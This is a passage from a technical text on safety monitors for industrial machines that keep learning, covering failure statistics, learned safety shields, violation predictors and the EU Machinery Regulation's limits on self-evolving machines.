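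Extending a monitor this way is sensible, but each rule covers only one more situation that somebody has described. For example, a marker shows where a guard is but not whether the guard has cracked. The cameras alone would have to detect a visitor who isn't wearing a radio tag.

### Permitted values that are dangerous together

A load carried around a turn of radius r at speed v accelerates sideways at v²/r. If the load's centre of gravity is 1.2 metres above the deck and 0.4 metres in from the edge of the stack, the stack tips over at about 9.8 × 0.4/1.2 = 3.3 metres per second squared. If the monitor permits speeds up to 2 metres per second and turns as tight as 1 metre, a turn at both limits produces 4 metres per second squared, which is enough to tip the stack.

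| Manoeuvre | Speed (m/s) | Turning radius (m) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide turn at full speed | 2 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Tight turn at low speed | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Tight turn at full speed | 2 | 1 | 4.0 |

A tight turn at full speed tips the load, although the speed and the turn are each within their limits. A careful human driver would rarely try this, but a policy that is rewarded more for quick deliveries will tend towards it, because the fastest journey often combines the highest speed with the tightest turns.

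Once engineers know about this combination, they can simply limit v²/r itself, for example to 2.5, which still allows about 1.6 metres per second in the tightest turn. The safe sets described earlier treat speed and distance together in the same way. Finding all the combinations that matter is much harder. Ten quantities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and most of these are harmless. A simulator can search for the dangerous ones automatically, but only if it models the relevant physics, which in this case includes the tipping of loads.

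Some dangerous combinations involve more than one machine. Two vehicles may each stop at the permitted distance from a packer and still trap her between them in a narrow aisle. Each monitor limits only its own vehicle, so preventing this requires a rule for the traffic as a whole.

### Sensors and power that fail together

The monitor's own parts can fail together even if the monitor is separate from the policy. Suppose the vehicle's stop circuit has two relays, either of which can cut the power. Each develops a hidden fault at a rate of 0.002 a year, and a technician tests both once a year. If the faults are independent, both relays will fail in the same year about once in 250,000 years.

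Engineers call the fraction of failures that have a shared cause the beta factor. If it is 5 per cent, shared faults disable both relays about once in 10,000 years, and if it is 15 per cent, about once in 3,300 years. Even a small shared fraction therefore accounts for nearly all the risk.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They propose beta factors of 11 to 20 per cent for the main types of equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in the handbook then in use. For gas detectors, the figure rises from 7 to 15 per cent. The results varied a lot, and some installations had no shared failures in certain equipment groups. These numbers come from equipment such as valves and gas detectors rather than factory scanners, so they don't transfer directly to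 the vehicle, but they are still a good reason to distrust a calculation that assumes independence.

The usual remedy is to combine different kinds of sensor. In Di Paco and colleagues' prototype, glare could disable the cameras without affecting the radio tags. The team argues that using both reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers, which seems too optimistic if a simple rule combines their readings. Suppose each sensor independently misses 1 per cent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe situations. If either sensor can stop the machine, misses fall to 0.01 per cent, but false alarms rise to about 2 per cent. If both must detect a danger before the machine stops, the figures are reversed. Letting either sensor stop the machine is safer but causes more needless stops.

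Different sensors may still share a power supply. The designer can handle a complete loss of power by making the machine stop whenever a signal disappears, as the prototype does. A brief dip in voltage is harder to handle because it could leave both sensors reporting an old reading. Different sensors may also share a maintenance technician, who can enter the same wrong distance into both a scanner and a camera.

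### When the stop does the harm

Suppose an overhead crane learns to carry loads faster. A load hangs on a 5-metre rope and moves at 1 metre per second. If the monitor stops the trolley instantly, the load swings on by

v√(L/g) = 1 × √(5/9.8) ≈ 0.7 metres,

where L is the length of the rope and g the acceleration due to gravity. The load will hit somebody standing half a metre in front of it. If an electromagnet holds the load, cutting all the power will drop it.

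Safety systems often treat the fastest stop as the best. Pilz, which sells safety controls, calls this the "dogma of the fastest possible shutdown" in a white paper on fault tolerance, though the paper is largely concerned with lost production. Di Paco and colleagues compare a stop that removes power from the robot with one that keeps the power on. They consider removing power safer, but it may ruin a workpiece after hours of machining. With a suspended load, however, keeping the power on can be both safer and cheaper.

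The designer can choose a different safe action for each situation. The crane might slow its trolley over several seconds, keep the magnet on with a separate battery, and lower the load once the floor is clear. However, this sequence needs a working motor, battery and sensor, whereas losing power is enough to engage a spring-loaded brake. The sequence also takes longer, so the monitor has to intervene earlier.

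Sometimes the machine can no longer reach its safe state, for example when the last switch in the circuit has welded shut. In a simple self-testing circuit, a warning may then be enough, but only up to performance level c, according to the German accident insurers' current handbook on machine controls, *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025). The warning only works if somebody notices it and gets out of the way.

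Learning can also make each stop more dangerous without making stops more frequent. If the policy doubles the crane's speed, the load swings 1.4 metres after an instant stop. The crane's speed limit therefore has to account for stops as well as normal operation.

### People who adapt to the machine

Packers who work beside a conventional vehicle learn where it turns and step aside out of habit. When a learning vehicle changes its route, this habit can put them in the wrong place. Some will start watching the vehicle instead of their work, and others will rely on the protective stop and walk in front of it because it has always stopped before.

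Mattiuzzo and colleagues give an example of a warning system that keeps learning, but they state in a footnote that the example does not address how the system might affect operators' behaviour. An operator who has received reliable warnings for a year may stop checking the danger zone before starting work. People then depend on the warning for part of their safety, although the risk assessment did not count it as reducing the risk.

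Frequent stops can also lead people to bypass the protection. Pilz notes that people often blame safety equipment for unwanted downtime, which gives them an incentive to manipulate it. Di Paco and colleagues write that many incidents occur when operators work with tampered or missing safeguards. If the vehicle keeps blocking the aisle because its policy steers it too close to people, somebody may eventually switch off the scanner.

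The strength of these effects is hard to predict because it depends on the workers and the pressure they are under. The factory can make the vehicle more predictable by projecting its next few metres of travel onto the floor. It can also introduce new routes only on fixed days, after telling the staff, but this gives up some of the benefit of continuous learning. Neither measure prevents people from becoming careless around a vehicle that always stops.

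### When learning calls on the monitor more often

Someone who steps in front of the vehicle because it always stops also makes the monitor act more often. This increases the monitor's demand rate, which is the number of times a safety function has to act in a given period. Mattiuzzo and colleagues do not allow a learned strategy to raise this rate above the one assumed in the risk assessment.

They apply this even to two of the examples that ISO considers harmless, the palletiser and the laser cutter. The palletiser has a safety function that enforces limits on package size and weight, and a worse loading strategy would trigger it more often. On the laser cutter, a worker may have to enter the guarded area to clear a part that the machine failed to remove, so people will go through the guards more often if the machine learns a strategy that causes more jams.

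Suppose the designer assessed the vehicle for an aisle that people rarely enter, and assumed that the protective stop would have to act once in ten years. The policy then learns a short cut among the packers, and the stop has to act once a day, so demands rise from 0.1 to 365 a year. The monitor has a probability of 0.001 of failing when needed, and the effect of the extra demands depends on how it fails.

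The scanner may fail independently each time a person steps in front of the vehicle, with a 0.001 chance of not detecting them. Expected failures then rise in proportion to how often this happens. They go from 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year (one in 10,000 years) if someone steps in front once every ten years, to 365 × 0.001 = 0.365 a year (one in less than three years) if someone does so once a day.

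It may instead fail through a lasting fault, such as a relay that sticks and stays stuck until somebody tests it. Suppose such faults occur at a rate of λ = 0.002 a year and a technician tests the relay every T = 1 year. A fault then remains hidden for half a year on average, so the chance of finding the relay stuck at a random moment is λT/2 = 0.001, the same as before. For a monitor with a single channel, King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives the rate of accidents as

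H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2)),

where D is the number of demands a year. When D is small, this is close to D × λT/2, the simple product of demands and failure probability. When D is large, the exponential term disappears and H approaches λ.

| Demands on the monitor | Failures a year from fresh misses | Failures a year from lasting faults |
|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Once a year | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
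| Once a month | 0.012 | 0.0020 |
| Once a day | 0.365 | 0.0020 |

### Why a lasting fault has a ceiling

Fresh misses occur independently on each demand, whereas lasting faults make successive demands turn out almost the same, because a relay that worked yesterday will almost certainly work today. An accident can happen only after the relay sticks, which occurs 0.002 times a year however often people step in front of the vehicle. More frequent demands only shorten the time between the fault and the accident.

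King shows how easily a calculation can go wrong here, using a safety function with 0.04 dangerous faults a year, a yearly test and 100 demands a year. Multiplying the demands by the failure probability gives two accidents a year, although the function has a dangerous fault only once in 25 years. Guidance from HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, therefore restricts the simple equations to functions with at most one demand a year and at most two demands per test.

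However, the ceiling depends on somebody repairing the relay after the first failure. A relay that stays stuck for half a year will leave about 180 daily demands unprotected. The average over many years is still 0.365 unprotected demands a year, the same as with fresh misses, but they occur in rare, long runs. If the first demand in a run injures somebody, the factory will take the vehicle out of service and the run will end. But if the packer jumps aside and nobody reports the failure, the vehicle will keep operating without a working stop.

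### Which parts behave in which way

Relays, valves and brakes mostly develop lasting faults. Sensors that detect people have more one-off misses, because clothing, posture, lighting and nearby objects differ at each encounter. Most protective stops use both kinds of part, so learning can change which contributes more to the risk by changing how often the stop is needed. If the stop is needed once in ten years, the relay and the scanner in this example contribute about equally. If it is needed once a day, the scanner contributes about 180 times as much as the relay.

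The distinction is not perfect. A dirty scanner window is a lasting fault, because it can hide everyone until somebody cleans it. Fresh misses may not be independent either. If dark trousers are hard to detect and one packer wears them every day, most of the misses will involve that packer.

A learning policy can also raise the probability of a miss. Suppose the engineers deduct points for every override, as in the trials described earlier. When the scanner fails to detect a packer and nobody gets hurt, the learning program records a quick journey without a penalty. The policy may therefore start to favour a corner where the scanner often misses people. The miss probability of 0.001 measured on the old route would then be too low for the new one.

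Performance levels do not reveal this problem, because they express faults as a rate per hour. A relay with 0.002 dangerous faults a year fails at 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the band for level d, whatever the demand rate. The daily fresh misses are equivalent to 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which would be in the band for level a. The hardware's level is therefore a poor guide to how often the scanner will miss someone. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (Slovenian for "Safety of machinery", 2026), a draft standard for sensors that protect people, sets separate requirements for this, including minimum detection probabilities at high demand rates and limits on how often the surroundings may cause a sensor to lose its ability to detect.

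King is mainly concerned with the opposite mistake. In his case study from the oil and gas industry, a pressure safety function had to act about 22 times a year. By the simple product, the function needed safety integrity level 2, but by the correct calculation it needed only level 1, which is cheaper. That saving is justified for a function that fails through lasting faults, but applying the same ceiling to a scanner's fresh misses would leave out most of the risk.

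### More tests and more wear

More frequent testing reduces the risk from lasting faults, but the test rate has to rise with the demand rate. For a single-channel circuit that tests itself, Hauke and colleagues recommend at least 100 tests for every demand. That means a test every five weeks if there is one demand in ten years, or about every 14 minutes if there is one a day. They accept as few as 25 tests per demand, or roughly one an hour for daily demands, which raises the failure rate by at most about 10 per cent. The rule does not apply if the circuit tests itself at the moment of the demand and can still reach a safe state in time.

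An electronic circuit can easily test itself this often. But a stuck contactor, the heavy relay that cuts power to the motor, usually goes unnoticed until it has to open, and each test would mean stopping the vehicle. Hauke and colleagues also warn that people often skip manual tests because they are busy or find them inconvenient.

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, reach a similar conclusion for a gas flare system. If its engineers specify a failure probability per demand, the system needs about 4 tests a year with 2 demands a year, and 36 tests with 20 demands. They consider such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because tests cause wear, and propose counting successful responses to real demands as tests. Frequent demands can therefore sometimes help. For example, if the vehicle has two relays and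 checks both at every stop, a daily stop will reveal the first stuck relay within a day, probably long before the other fails.

Frequent demands can also raise the fault rate by wearing out the parts. DGUV calculates the mean time to a dangerous failure, in years, as B/(0.1n), where n is the number of operations a year and B is the number of operations by which a tenth of the parts have failed dangerously. B is typically 1.3 million for a contactor under full load. One stop a day causes practically no wear. But if the policy drives the machine so close to people that the contactor opens once a minute for 16 hours every day, the mean time falls to 37 years, or 0.027 faults a year. That is more than ten times the ceiling in the example.

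### Counting and limiting the overrides

The most direct way to control the demand rate is to count how often the monitor stops the vehicle. Wolny and colleagues name the likelihood of safety-critical situations as a typical uncertainty, and a count of stops provides field data on it. If the designer's assumption of one stop in ten years were correct, the chance of any stop in a given month would be less than 1 per cent, so a single stop that month would strongly suggest that the assumption is wrong. The count should separate protective stops from routine speed reductions, which may happen hundreds of times a day without anyone being at risk.

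The engineers can also set a hard limit. For example, the vehicle could park after ten protective stops in a year until somebody has found the cause. With fresh misses at 0.001 per demand, this keeps the expected failures to about 0.01 a year instead of 0.365. Switching to an older, frozen policy would be less disruptive, but it helps only if that policy causes fewer demands, which it may not in a crowded aisle, where people will step in front of any vehicle.

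The counter records only the people the scanner detected. If the scanner missed half the people who stepped in front of the vehicle, the count would be half as high and the vehicle would appear safer. A separate camera can check for this by recording people who step in front of the vehicle, including those who cause no stop. But it takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of a miss is no higher than 0.001. At one encounter a day, that would take more than eight years. Staged tests are much quicker, but they cover only the situations the testers think of. Neither method counts a person whom both the scanner and the camera miss.

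## Can the safety limits themselves be learned?

A fixed limit has to be safe in the worst conditions the machine will meet. The transport vehicle's speed limit of 1.36 metres per second, which allows for worn brakes, is about 16 per cent below the 1.62 that would be safe with good brakes. Allowances for a dusty floor or an overhanging load would lower it further.

Fixed shields also need a model of the machine, and often nobody has an exact one. A vehicle that learns in operation collects much of the missing information, which could be used to set the limits too. Researchers have tried re-estimating the shield, enlarging a safe set step by step, and training a program to predict violations.

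### Re-estimating the shield from operating data

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that engineers know which outcomes each action can have, but not how likely they are. For example, a sharp turn on a painted patch of floor may leave the vehicle in its lane or make it slide out, and only experience will show how often it slides. Their algorithm learns these probabilities, the shield and the policy together. With their standard settings, it works as follows:

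1. Every 1,000 episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task), the program estimates all the probabilities from the outcomes counted so far and computes a new shield.
2. In each state, the shield permits the actions after which the machine can still stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 95 per cent.
3. If no action is that safe, the shield permits those within one percentage point of the safest.
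4. At 95 per cent of steps, the machine takes the best permitted action according to the policy. At the other 5 per cent, it takes a random action, whether or not the shield permits it.
5. The program adds the outcome to its counts and updates the policy.

The estimates in the first step are uncertain. Suppose the vehicle has slid in 3 of 100 sharp turns. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that after n trials the true probability lies within

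√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the observed 3 per cent, except with probability δ. If δ is 5 per cent, this margin is 13.6 percentage points after 100 turns and 1.4 points after 10,000. A robust shield assumes the worst value in the interval. If sliding is the only danger and the threshold is 5 per cent, it blocks the turn after 100 trials, when the worst value is 16.6 per cent, and permits it after 10,000, when the worst value is 4.4 per cent. An optimistic shield assumes the best value and permits the turn from the start.

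A real shield depends on many such estimates. If the chance that any of 1,000 estimates is wrong must stay within the same 5 per cent, each can have only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being wrong. The vehicle then needs about 13,000 turns on that patch before the shield permits turning there. At 100 turns a day, that takes more than four months.

When data are scarce, almost every action looks unsafe, so the robust shield mostly relies on the third step. This protection is weak because the "safest" action is then the best guess of a model with hardly any information. The first update usually changes the shield substantially. In three of the five simulated tasks, the policy's reward fell after updates and recovered as the policy adapted.

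The random actions in the fourth step deliberately bypass the shield. Without them, the shield would treat an untried action much like one known to be dangerous, and would never get the data that could show it was safe. When Brorholt and colleagues applied the shield to the random actions too, the policy eventually stopped exploring once it had one permitted route, and in two tasks it missed better ones. But if 5 per cent of actions are random, a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second will issue 1,800 random commands an hour that the shield doesn't check. This would be acceptable near people only if a separate, fixed monitor checked those commands.

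In most tasks, training with the adaptive shield produced about as many violations as training with a shield computed from the true probabilities. Training without a shield was generally less safe. The results depended heavily on how many steps the shield looked ahead. The table shows results for two tasks, averaged over 100 repetitions. In "crossroads", the policy chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping. In "gravity", it collects rewards close to a well that can pull it in.

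| Steps looked ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In both tasks, safer behaviour came with much less reward. The best interval between updates also varied by task. In a task with a stationary predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.0 to 9.7 per cent. In "gravity", the same change reduced the share from 8.2 per cent to zero, but the reward fell from 12.92 to −2.32.

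In a simulation where one aircraft had to avoid another, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5 per cent. A robust shield was not the safest choice. The policy had found a mediocre route early and used it often, so the uncertainty intervals for that route became narrow. Other routes, some perhaps safer, kept wide intervals and so looked worse, and the shield kept the aircraft on the route with the most data.

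These figures come from an estimator without a statistical guarantee. The version with Hoeffding intervals has one, but it sometimes remained too imprecise to be useful. Both versions also assume that the true probabilities never change. Suppose the vehicle slides on 3 per cent of its first 10,000 turns, then somebody polishes the floor and the rate rises to 20 per cent. After another 500 turns, the pooled estimate is only 3.8 per cent.

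### Growing a safe set on separate evidence

A more careful method starts with a small set of states that engineers already accept and enlarges it only after a separate test. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for sets in which, from every state, some choice of actions keeps the machine inside the set for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Such a set is the probabilistic counterpart of the invariant set described earlier.

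While the policy works under the current shield, the program records what each action leads to and uses these records to propose a larger set of states. It starts with every state the safety rule allows and deletes those for which a cautious estimate of the probability of staying inside the set is below 1 − ε. It repeats this until no more states need deleting. Before the proposed set takes effect, the program collects a fresh sample and tests the set on it once. If every state in the set passes, the shield adopts the set, along with the permitted actions calculated from the fresh sample.

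Testing the set on the records that produced it can make an unsafe set look safe. Suppose the engineers consider allowing fast turns on 1,000 new patches of floor, and the vehicle actually slides in 10 per cent of turns on every patch, which is too often. They try each patch 20 times. By luck alone, about 122 patches will show no slides, and a program that looks for safe patches will propose exactly those. Testing these patches on the same records would show 2,440 turns without a slide, but another 2,440 turns on them would produce about 244 slides.

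The mathematics has the same problem. The confidence level applies only to a set fixed before the test data are collected, because a set chosen to fit the data will tend to fit its errors too. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore require the two samples to be independent. A fixed driving policy collects the test sample from fresh starts, and neither the learning program nor the search for a larger set may use it. Splitting one batch of records in half afterwards isn't enough. The two samples may come from the same period, as long as nothing learned from the first affects how the second is collected.

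Each new proposal also needs a fresh sample, and the risk of error still grows with the number of tests. If every test has a 5 per cent chance of passing an unsound set, and the program proposes 20 unsound sets, the chance of passing at least one can be as high as 64 per cent. The engineers could limit the total risk to 5 per cent by allowing each test only a 0.25 per cent chance of error, but this requires more data. Hashimoto and colleagues leave the exact accounting for repeated updates to future work.

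The test used a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley without exceeding a permitted range of position and speed. With each of two learning algorithms, 9 of 30 runs stayed within the range without a shield, and all 30 did with one. The shield raised the number of runs that reached the goal from 23 to 28 with one algorithm but lowered it from 23 to 20 with the other, probably because the car needs momentum and the shield restricts it near the edge of the set. Thirty runs without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. The experiment used a hand-tuned safety margin instead of the confidence levels in the theorem, so it supports the method but does not demonstrate the guarantee.

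On a factory floor, the test sample would be awkward to collect because it has to include the new states, which means driving where nobody has yet shown that driving is safe. The factory could close the floor and collect the sample at night, but then there would be no pedestrians, and the floor might be cleaner than usual.

The algorithm also has an optional rule that the accepted set may never shrink, to stop random errors in the data from removing parts of it that have already passed. This rule would be a mistake for the vehicle, because the true safe set gets smaller as the brakes wear, and the monitor must be able to shrink the accepted set to match.

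### Predicting violations from the policy's own estimates

An earlier approach trains a program to recognise trouble without using a safe set. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) uses the policy's Q-values, which are its estimates of the total future reward for each available action. It groups situations whose Q-values fall in the same bands, which reduces 115,730 recorded situations to 136 groups in a simulated motorway task. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then uses the groups visited so far to estimate how likely the run is to end in a violation. SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95 per cent interval around this estimate exceeds 50 per cent.

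Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on 1,000 runs of each of three simulated tasks:

| Task | Violations | Predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 | 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
| Driving a weak car out of a valley | 132 | 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
| Driving on a motorway | 59 | 40 | 46 | 3.1 |

SMARLA did very well on the two simple tasks. On the motorway task, which is the closest to the transport vehicle, it missed 19 of 59 collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. A variant that counts how often the car visits each group made better predictions late in a run, but it raised false alarms in 7.1 per cent of safe runs, compared with 4.8 per cent for the original.

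Even the lower false-alarm rate would be too high for a machine that rarely has accidents. If one journey in a million ended in a collision, a 4.8 per cent rate would produce about 48,000 false alarms for every real collision. Training data are another obstacle. The motorway version was trained on 222 runs that ended in a collision, and a factory could obtain that many only in a simulator.

SMARLA also depends on the policy it monitors. If the policy's sensors miss a packer, its Q-values will look like those for an empty aisle, and SMARLA will raise no alarm. The policies in these tests had finished training. In a policy that keeps learning, the same Q-value can come to mean something else, so the forest would need retraining too. When a run entered a group absent from the training data, Zolfagharian and colleagues ignored that group instead of stopping the machine. This did little harm in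 their tests, where such groups were few. On a learning vehicle, unfamiliar groups could be the first evidence that the policy has changed.

More recent work tests whether a learned limit still holds. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a learned function B that is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe set. If B's expected next value is never higher than its current value, a machine that starts at B = 0.05 stays safe with a probability of at least 95 per cent. But a function learned in a simulator may lack this property on the real machine.

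The monitor therefore accumulates evidence against B during each run. The score starts at 1, and each time B changes by an amount b, the monitor multiplies the score by 1 + λb, where λ is a stake chosen before the change is known. If B has the required property, the probability that the score reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the run lasts. An alarm threshold of 20 thus keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5 per cent. If B rises by 0.02 at every step and the stake is 10, each step multiplies the score by 1.2, and the monitor raises the alarm after 17 steps.

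On the vehicle, that is 1.7 seconds, in which it travels about 2.5 metres at 1.5 metres per second. This would be far too slow for a protective stop. Cao and colleagues say that an alarm is evidence against the learned function and does not directly predict that the machine is about to become unsafe. The bound also applies only to false alarms, not to how often a bad function goes undetected. Still, the method could have detected the polished floor that the pooled counts concealed. In a test on a learned robot policy, it reduced the number of unsafe runs when combined with a prepared intervention, and it took only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

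### What a monitor loses by learning

The strongest reason for using an independent monitor was that its guarantee held for any policy. If the monitor learns from the same machine, the guarantee depends on the policy again, because the policy determines where the vehicle goes and so what data the monitor receives. The policy came to favour the corner because the scanner often misses people there. A learned monitor that relies on the same scanner would record many journeys there without a person nearby, classify the corner as safe, and raise the speed limit, repeating the policy's mistake for the same reason.

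A learned monitor also needs the kind of proof it was meant to make unnecessary, because it faces much the same demands that Mattiuzzo and colleagues make of the vehicle with learned speed adjustment. EU machinery law requires an outside body to assess safety functions that learn. Adding a second monitor to check the first, as Cao and colleagues do, helps detect errors but doesn't supply the missing proof.

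This objection is convincing when the learned limit replaces the fixed one. It is weaker when the model has stopped learning or works within a fixed limit.

### A frozen tree in a die-casting plant

The die-casting plant described by Mattiuzzo and colleagues uses a learned model that engineers can verify. The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. It checks for faults in the pressure and temperature sensors, the network and the hardware, and triggers a safe stop if it finds one. One question might be whether the pressure is changing while the piston stands still, and a yes would point to a faulty sensor. An engineer can follow every branch, and the tree no longer learns, so recognised methods for verifying ordinary software are sufficient.

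The tree adds a layer of protection, and Mattiuzzo and colleagues note that it also allows the plant to use fewer redundant parts at the same level of safety. The verification is therefore essential, because if the plant has no second pressure sensor on the grounds that the tree can detect a fault in the first, a fault that the tree misses may leave the plant unprotected.

It also works only for small models. Mattiuzzo and colleagues warn that even decision trees can become too complex to assess in advance. SMARLA's forest, for example, averages many trees over 136 to 13,171 groups of situations. Nobody could check every combination by hand, even if the forest were frozen so that it no longer changed.

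A frozen model also cannot adapt to changes such as worn brakes or a different floor until somebody trains and verifies a new version. It can still recover some of the performance lost to a crude worst-case limit if its training data cover the conditions in which it will be used.

### Limits that may only tighten

Another way to answer the objection is to let the monitor learn continuously but only in the cautious direction. The vehicle then obeys

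speed limit = min(fixed limit, learned limit).

Suppose the learned part estimates how fast the vehicle can brake, based on recent stops. If the brakes are unexpectedly weak and the estimate is 0.9 metres per second squared, the formula for stopping distance gives a maximum speed of 1.30 metres per second. This is below the fixed limit of 1.36, so the vehicle slows down. If the estimate is 1.5, the formula gives 1.62, but the fixed limit still applies. Even a nonsensical estimate cannot make the vehicle exceed the fixed limit, so nobody has to prove that the estimate is right. If the learned part could also raise the limit, one wrong estimate could permit a speed from which the vehicle cannot stop in time.

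This rule removes the extra speed that was the original reason for learning the limits. Raising the fixed limit to 1.62 would restore that speed, but safety would then depend on the learned part to reduce the limit when the brakes wear, so the argument for leaving that part unproven would no longer hold.

Tightening a limit can also be dangerous in itself. Suppose a forklift follows the vehicle at a distance of 2 metres, both travelling at 1.5 metres per second, and the learned limit suddenly drops to 0.5 metres per second. A drive function that finds the vehicle above its limit will stop it. If the forklift has equally good brakes but its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the forklift needs a gap of 2.25 metres and hits the vehicle. The driver had no reason to expect a stop, because no person or obstacle was in the way. At SMARLA's motorway false-alarm rate, a vehicle making 100 journeys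 a day would stop needlessly about five times a day. Frequent stops cause wear and tempt people to bypass the monitor.

A more basic difficulty with shields is that adding a learned one to a fixed one can leave no permitted action. For example, the fixed shield might permit only braking or a left turn while the learned one permits only a right turn. Similarly, a smaller set of permitted states inside an invariant set need not be invariant itself, so the machine may be unable to stay within it. The simulated aircraft is a milder example, because avoiding unfamiliar routes kept it on a risky one.

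So the asymmetry holds only if the machine can tighten its limits safely. The engineers can ensure this by treating the learned limit as another disturbance in the proof, which must then show that a safe action exists whatever value the learned part produces and whenever that value changes. If two shields disagree, the fixed one must decide. For the vehicle, the learned part could lower the speed limit by at most half a metre per second each second and leave sudden stops to the conventional scanner. The forklift in the example would then close the gap by about 0.8 metres and stay clear.

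## What do the law and the standards require of a machine that keeps learning?

European Union law will soon come close to requiring a monitor with limits that the machine cannot raise by learning. From January 2027, manufacturers must fix the limits of a machine's safety functions in the risk assessment, and must confine a learning machine to a defined task and space. The rule on task and space appears to come from a study for the Dutch government.

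### A Dutch proposal to limit the movement space

In *Essential H&S Requirements for Industrial Machines Equipped with Machine Learning* (2018), Steijn, Janssens and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO asked what the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive should require of machines that learn. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment commissioned the study. The researchers concentrated on machines that keep learning in operation, because they expected new risks there. They reviewed the literature, took part in a workshop and interviewed twelve experts, nine of them scientists.

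One example is a welding robot that starts before the people nearby have put on their goggles. People had always worn goggles near this robot, so nobody had injured an eye, and the robot had learned that welding was harmless.

Their main remedy is for the manufacturer to define the space in which the machine may try new actions, restrict that space if necessary, and adjust the area closed to people accordingly. A conventional machine repeats one movement and uses only part of the space it can reach, so people can safely stand in the rest, but a learning machine may eventually use all of it.

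This works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor. The transport vehicle shares the floor with packers, so nobody can close its whole movement space to people. A boundary can keep the vehicle away from the welding bay, but people inside the boundary still depend on the scanner and the speed limit for their safety.

Six TNO experts scored nine draft requirements from 0 (not important) to 3 (very important), which gives a maximum total of 18.

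| Draft requirement | Total score | What TNO did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | 16 | Dropped, because the directive already had one |
| Log and keep decisions | 15 | Kept |
| Respond to people appropriately | 14 | Kept |
| Communicate what it will do and why | 14 | Kept without the word "why" |
| Make no assessments about injury or damage | 14 | Kept in different words |
| Keep new behaviour within defined limits | 14 | Kept in different words |
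| Make actions traceable | 10 | Kept |
| Register tests publicly in advance | 6 (from four experts) | Dropped |
| Separate supervised from unsupervised learning | 3 | Replaced by a duty to make errors correctable |

The scores show what six colleagues at one organisation thought important. They provide no evidence that any of these requirements would prevent accidents. The experts also disagreed quite a lot: three gave the limits to new behaviour a 3, two gave them a 2, and the specialist in behavioural modelling and algorithm testing gave them a 1.

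The experts preferred "actions" to "behaviour" and thought that the meaning of a defined working environment needed more discussion. In TNO's final list, machine learning must not cause a machine to "perform actions that exceed its defined task and movement space". (An earlier page of the same study still has "working environment" in the version it calls definitive.)

### Almost the same words in EU law

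Five years later, the phrase reappeared in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces the directive and applies directly in every member state. Annex III contains the mandatory essential health and safety requirements. Under section 1.2.1 of that annex, control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed for varying levels of autonomy must not cause the machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

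The regulation does not cite TNO, but the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. An introductory paragraph of the regulation also describes advanced machines as working on defined tasks in structured environments while learning to perform new actions. TNO had already used nearly the same sentence, and both texts give a construction site as an example of an unstructured environment.

The rule applies to the control system, which includes the monitor. A learned policy may therefore propose a route through the welding bay, as long as another part of the control system stops the vehicle from taking it. On this reading, the rule does not require anyone to prove what the policy has learned.

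The monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches the boundary. If the movement space ends at a painted line, a vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second with worn brakes must start to stop at least 1.43 metres before the line.

The regulation's main list defines 36 terms but not "task" or "movement space", so the manufacturer has to decide how narrowly to define both. A manufacturer who defines the space as the whole factory and the task as moving goods would satisfy the wording but gain very little safety. The wording also does not mention speed or force, so a vehicle that learns to drive twice as fast down an approved aisle is still inside its movement space.

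Other parts of the regulation partly fill this gap. A machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way if that could lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover the foreseeable ways the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve.

### Limits that learning may not change

Section 1.2.1 of the European Union's text also has a rule for every control system, whether it learns or not. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment, and "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules" that the machine or its operators generate, even during a learning phase, if such changes could lead to hazardous situations.

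The grammar is slightly unclear about whether the machine generates the settings or the modifications. The same section later repeats the prohibition with an extra comma, and that version clearly covers modifications by the machine or by operators.

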